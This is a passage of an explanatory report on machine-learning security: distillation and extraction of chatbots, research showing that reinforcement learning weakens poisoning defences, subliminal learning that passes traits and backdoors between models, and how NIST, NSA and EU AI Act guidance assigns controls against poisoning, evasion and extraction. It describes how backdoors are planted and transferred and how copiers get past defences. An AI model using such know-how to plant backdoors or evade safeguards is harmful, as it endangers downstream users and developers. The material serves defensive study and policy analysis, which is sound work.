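For language models, the copier's most important counter to this defence is further training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to problems with known solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This gives the copier an independent check on the content of the stolen data, which no hash could provide.

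Researchers poisoned a chatbot's answers with antidistillation sampling, trained copies on those answers, and then trained the copies further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Data for distillation (relative fall in the owner's accuracy) | Small Qwen copy: before → after further training | Larger Llama copy: before → after further training |
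|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% → 40.3% | 12.1% → 24.3% |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0% → 40.6% | 18.5% → 27.9% |
| Low poisoning (10%) | 34.9% → 40.8% | 17.1% → 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning (30%) | 30.7% → 41.3% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| High poisoning (86%) | 13.1% → 34.3% | Not tested |

The Qwen results support the paper's title, since low and mild poisoning made no difference after further training. But a model with no stolen data reached 40.3%, so copying had hardly helped and the defence had little advantage to remove. The evidence is slightly stronger on Minerva, the hardest of the three tests for this model together with MATH500. Copying added 2.5 points there, and the poisoned copies kept nearly all of that gain.

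The Llama results were the opposite. Unpoisoned answers improved the copy by 3.6 points after further training, while poisoned ones left it two to three points worse than using no stolen data. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suspect that the copy did worse simply because it learned from a worse model. For an owner who wants to deter copying, the reason matters less than the chatbot's loss of accuracy. Even the low setting made it 10% less accurate for everyone, which Javaheri and colleagues think few companies would accept.

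Javaheri and colleagues have stronger evidence against the short summaries that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic return in place of a model's hidden reasoning. They had a weak public model expand summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into detailed reasoning, which need not match the original. For the first two, they also had the full hidden reasoning for comparison. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on the expanded summaries did about as well on hard problems as copies trained on the full reasoning. Training on reasoning that the weak model wrote without the summaries brought no benefit, so the useful information must have come from the summaries.

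The copies had at most three billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics. In an experiment with public models, a small gap between summaries and full reasoning reappeared after a second round of training. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on the copies' size. Leaving steps out of a proof hurts both the researcher who asked for it and the copier, because both need every step.

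Some measures are still useful despite this argument. A company can refuse to answer questions on a whole subject, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5. This reportedly frustrated one attempt at distillation. Summarising the hidden reasoning also keeps passwords and other secrets in it from leaking.

For broader protection, Javaheri and colleagues recommend "batch-level" defences, which examine many related queries together. Thousands of coordinated requests for proofs may be suspicious even if each one looks innocent alone. They believe that current systems mostly detect copying after it has happened, and that real-time detection is hard when the queries come from many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns of 2026. Batch-level defences could also detect automated searches for jailbreaks, which send a model many related prompts, so they could protect against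 both extraction and evasion without altering the model's answers or training data.

However, reinforcement learning may not remove a hidden backdoor. It corrects only the behaviour that the copier checks, and a copier who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to test it. Javaheri and colleagues did not try this, and nobody has shown that the image defences would work on language models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

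A copy can also acquire traits that nobody intended to pass on. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a language model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest. The second model often answered "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

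A simplified calculation shows how this can happen if both models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. Let the teacher's parameters be $\theta_0+\Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T$ is the small change that gave it the trait. The student takes one training step to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs. If *J* describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the parameters, the student's parameters change by approximately

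$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

where η is the step size. The student never moves away from the teacher, and nearly always moves towards it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the models start from different parameters, because the same change can then mean something else. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points.

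Later work has made that condition less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment on small open models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
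|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is much weaker without it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction.

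The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, taught a Qwen model to prefer wolves in this way. The model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the test included the standard opening instruction used in training, but in 13% without it. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training in a Pythia model, so the adapter isn't always needed.

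Skills can also transfer from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got better at counting letters, but stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student built on a different base model did not improve. The paper reports that backdoors can transfer too.

So a company that distils a rival's chatbot into its own model is unlikely to pick up much this way, and the chatbot's owner can't rely on the effect to mark copies. The risk is greater for people who train on model outputs with permission, because they often fine-tune a model from the same family as the one that generated the data. Reading or filtering the text won't necessarily protect them. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, training on random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's still produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

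Such a developer needs to record exactly which model produced each batch of text, and should test the trained model for unwanted behaviour as well as inspecting the data. Starting from an unrelated base model reduces the risk further. Tang and colleagues also found that stating a preference at the start of each of the teacher's training documents, instead of at the end, left the teacher about as biased but passed much less of the preference to the student. The integrity of a teacher's training data therefore matters to everyone who trains on its answers.

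### An honest customer with a backdoored product

HoneypotNet assumes that nobody can tell a copier's queries from a customer's, so it gives both the same poisoned answers, even if the customer is allowed to train on them. For example, a small company that makes a phone app for identifying birds where there is no signal might pay for a large classifier's API, under a contract that allows it to train a small model on the answers. If the classifier's owner has installed HoneypotNet, the company will get poisoned answers.

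The company would be unlikely to notice, because in the bird experiment the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The trigger then worked on 78% of images, so anyone who learned the pattern could make the app misidentify birds. The owner's test for stolen models would also flag the app, and the company would need its contract to prove its innocence.

The "reverse attack" is hard to justify against anyone whose product has users, because it harms those users even if the company did steal the model. The owner can fairly reply that copying is a real loss, that no filter separates the guilty from the innocent, and that a bird app failing is a minor harm. But the last point depends on the product. The same method would work just as well on a classifier that sorts medical scans, and the people harmed would then be patients who have no part in the dispute.

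The main argument against the owner is that it concealed the defence. The company paid for the classifier's unaltered answers and agreed with the owner on how to use them. If the owner had disclosed that the answers were unsafe for training, and offered unaltered ones to licensed customers, the company could have avoided the harm. Disclosure would also warn copiers, but if they then went elsewhere, the owner would have got what it wanted. An owner who keeps the defence secret to catch more copiers also accepts that it will harm honest customers, who have no way to protect themselves.

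## How guidance and law assign controls to each attack

Guidance and law mostly treat secure training data as protection against poisoning. They either assign other controls to evasion and extraction or barely cover those attacks. Where they connect training data with evasion, the control is usually leaving harmful content out of the data rather than protecting the data against tampering.

### Separate defences in the NIST taxonomy

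For classifiers such as spam filters, Vassilev and colleagues list defences against poisoning, evasion and extraction separately. Access controls, data cleaning and proof of provenance appear only under poisoning. They warn that cleaning works less well against stealthy attacks than when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

They consider adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences against evasion. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check how a network behaves over a range of inputs, but it takes too much computation for large models. Against extraction, they list limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones, and designing models that reveal less through side channels, such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. They advise caution with all of these defences because a determined attacker with enough resources can bypass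 them.

According to the taxonomy, preventing extraction also hinders evasion attacks that need detailed knowledge of the model, but its argument for this does not involve protecting the training data.

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues suggest removing toxic or sensitive text from the training data, along with text that is useful mainly for developing unwanted abilities. They call this an indirect defence against malicious prompts, because it limits what a successful jailbreak can produce. They also warn that it can make a model worse at recognising harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of content selection in *Deep Ignorance*.

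NIST describes its guidance as voluntary and without legal force. In June 2025 it noted an error in the taxonomy's index of attacks, which it plans to address in a future update or revision.

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, two public catalogues that are not legally binding, also distinguish between these defences. ATLAS has separate entries for cleaning training data, hardening models and restricting queries. The OWASP AI Exchange separates threats during development, such as poisoning, from threats that arise through use, such as evasion and model theft.

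### Guidance on securing data

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is mainly for organisations that use AI systems. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing datasets and every later revision, controlling access, and encrypting stored data. These measures protect both the integrity and the secrecy of the data.

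The guidance is confusing about evasion. It warns that attackers may introduce adversarial examples "into datasets", then recommends measures that mostly apply before or during training, such as removing anomalies and securing the training pipeline. Cleaning the company's email archive would not stop the "good word" attack, because the spammer's edited email arrives after training, but a reader of the guidance could conclude that it would.

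The guidance comes closest to addressing model evasion and model stealing in a table of security tasks for each stage of a system's life. The table includes adversarial testing before release, then secure API endpoints and monitoring for unusual behaviour once the system is in use. It does not explain how to do these tasks, and the guidance recommends no query limits or other specific measures against copying a model. These omissions are reasonable in a document about data. The NSA, FBI and CISA covered copying separately in their September 2026 advisory on distillation.

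Some of the advice on poisoning now looks doubtful. The NSA recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues later found that a fixed number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. The NSA also suggests that gradual shifts in a model's performance probably come from changes in ordinary data, while abrupt ones point to an attack. This distinction could help detect poison that ruins a model's overall accuracy, but not a well-made backdoor.

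All of this is advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies, defence companies and critical infrastructure operators to review the guidance, but did not order them to follow it.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Of these texts, only the EU AI Act creates legal duties. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria. Article 15(5) separately covers cybersecurity, so a developer can't meet the Act's security duty just by having good data.

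According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article then lists the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which it defines as tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or "model evasion";
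- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

This list separates poisoning from evasion, so protecting the training data would not be enough where evasion is also a relevant risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar technical distinction between unexpected changes in a model's outputs caused by the model itself, its training data or its inputs.

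The article does not mention extraction. Someone who copies a filter by querying it doesn't alter its use, outputs or performance, so the general duty to resist such changes doesn't clearly apply. "Confidentiality attacks" could include extraction, which the NIST taxonomy classifies as a loss of confidential information about a model, but the phrase could also refer only to attacks that reveal training data. Because the wording is ambiguous, a developer of a high-risk system would be wise to plan for both kinds of attack.

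### Later dates and other ways to comply

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
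| Products and safety components covered by the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems may never have to comply, because a developer that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model unless its design changes significantly. The amended article doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change, although retraining can introduce new poisoned data. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

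The Omnibus also lets some developers meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. For some products in Annex I, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where other EU laws provide equal protection. A developer's duties for each attack may therefore depend on laws other than the AI Act.

An ordinary spam filter is probably not a high-risk system. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to protect people's health and safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Filtering advertisements out of office mail doesn't fit that definition, but the company's duties could change if a customer used the filter in a system where a blocked message could endanger someone.

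Another EU rule already connects training data with jailbreaks. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to do this. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, if their developers haven't taken adequate precautions. The regulation's introduction lists data cleaning as a possible precaution, along with refusal training, prompt and output filters, and abuse monitoring. Developers also have to consider how users might get round these measures. Data cleaning here again means selecting content, so signing the dataset would not help.

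### Choosing controls for a spam filter

The table compares the controls the company might use. The law requires none of them for an ordinary spam filter. Even for high-risk systems, Article 15(5) specifies attacks to address but lets the developer choose the controls.

| Control | Attack it addresses | Recommended by | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed datasets | Poisoning after the data are signed | NSA, Vassilev and colleagues | Recommendation |
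| Source vetting | Poisoning | NSA | Recommendation |
| Outlier removal | Poisoning | NSA, Vassilev and colleagues | Recommendation; works less well against stealthy poison |
| Access control for training data | Poisoning and theft of records | NSA, Vassilev and colleagues | Recommendation |
| Adversarial training | Evasion and some poisoning | Vassilev and colleagues, for evasion | Recommendation and experiments; can reduce accuracy |
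| Query limits | Extraction and evasion that needs many queries | Vassilev and colleagues | Recommendation, with a warning |
| Less detailed outputs | Extraction and some evasion | Vassilev and colleagues, for malicious prompts to generative models | Recommendation for that use; experiments on extraction |
| Outputs altered to mislead copiers | Extraction | Neither | Experiments only |
| Ownership tests | Extraction that has already happened | Neither | Experiments only |

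**Signed datasets and access control** make it harder for an intruder or a dishonest employee to change the archive unnoticed. The NSA also recommends keeping a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, and stopping training if the database fails its security check. Such records could help the company investigate evasion too. If a strange phrase gets spam past the filter, the company can find which training emails contain it and who supplied them, then retrain without those emails to check whether they were the cause. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a poisoning attack back to the training records responsible.

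**Source vetting.** The company can't fully follow the NSA's advice to use only authoritative sources where possible, because its spam filter has to learn from emails written by spammers. It can still check who labels those emails. For web data, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. The company could similarly accept a spam report only when several unrelated customers agree. But an attacker can still submit material in bulk. In a case Vassilev and colleagues take from ATLAS, someone uploaded many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform. This led VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to misclassify that family.

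The NSA recommends removing outliers, or statistically unusual records, before training. But the first emails in a new spam campaign may look unusual because the filter's training data contains nothing like them. Deleting them would make the filter less able to catch the rest of the campaign, so the company should have someone check unusual emails before discarding them.

**Adversarial training** is more useful if the company trains the filter on changes that spammers actually make. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without the optimisation methods common in research papers. For an email filter,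 comparable changes might include added words, misspellings and text hidden in images.

**Query limits** are hard to set for an email service. Copying the simple filter described earlier takes 10,000 queries, one for each word in its vocabulary. A customer with 200 employees who each receive 50 emails a day needs that many queries every day, so a limit low enough to stop the copier would also stop that customer's mail. Looking for unusual patterns, such as thousands of one-word emails, is more practical, though a copier could disguise the queries as ordinary mail. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

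**Less detailed outputs.** The company can also return only "spam" or "legitimate" to customers who don't need the score. This makes the model harder to copy but doesn't stop evasion, because some evasion attacks need only the final label. Proofpoint similarly suggested removing scores from email headers.

Neither the NIST taxonomy nor the NSA guidance recommends altered outputs or ownership tests for proving or punishing the theft of a model. The taxonomy discusses watermarks, but as a way to identify AI-generated content. A company that wants to identify copies of its filter therefore has to rely on experimental methods. The signed records that the NSA recommends to protect data from tampering could also support an ownership claim, as long as they show which emails the company used and when.

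A company that follows each list separately could still adopt defences that interfere with one another, such as outlier removal and a watermark planted in the data. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating a new defence for accuracy, robustness and other properties together, because improving one can make another worse. For the spam filter, that means repeating the tests for poisoning, evasion and extraction after adding each control, and checking how much legitimate mail the filter blocks.
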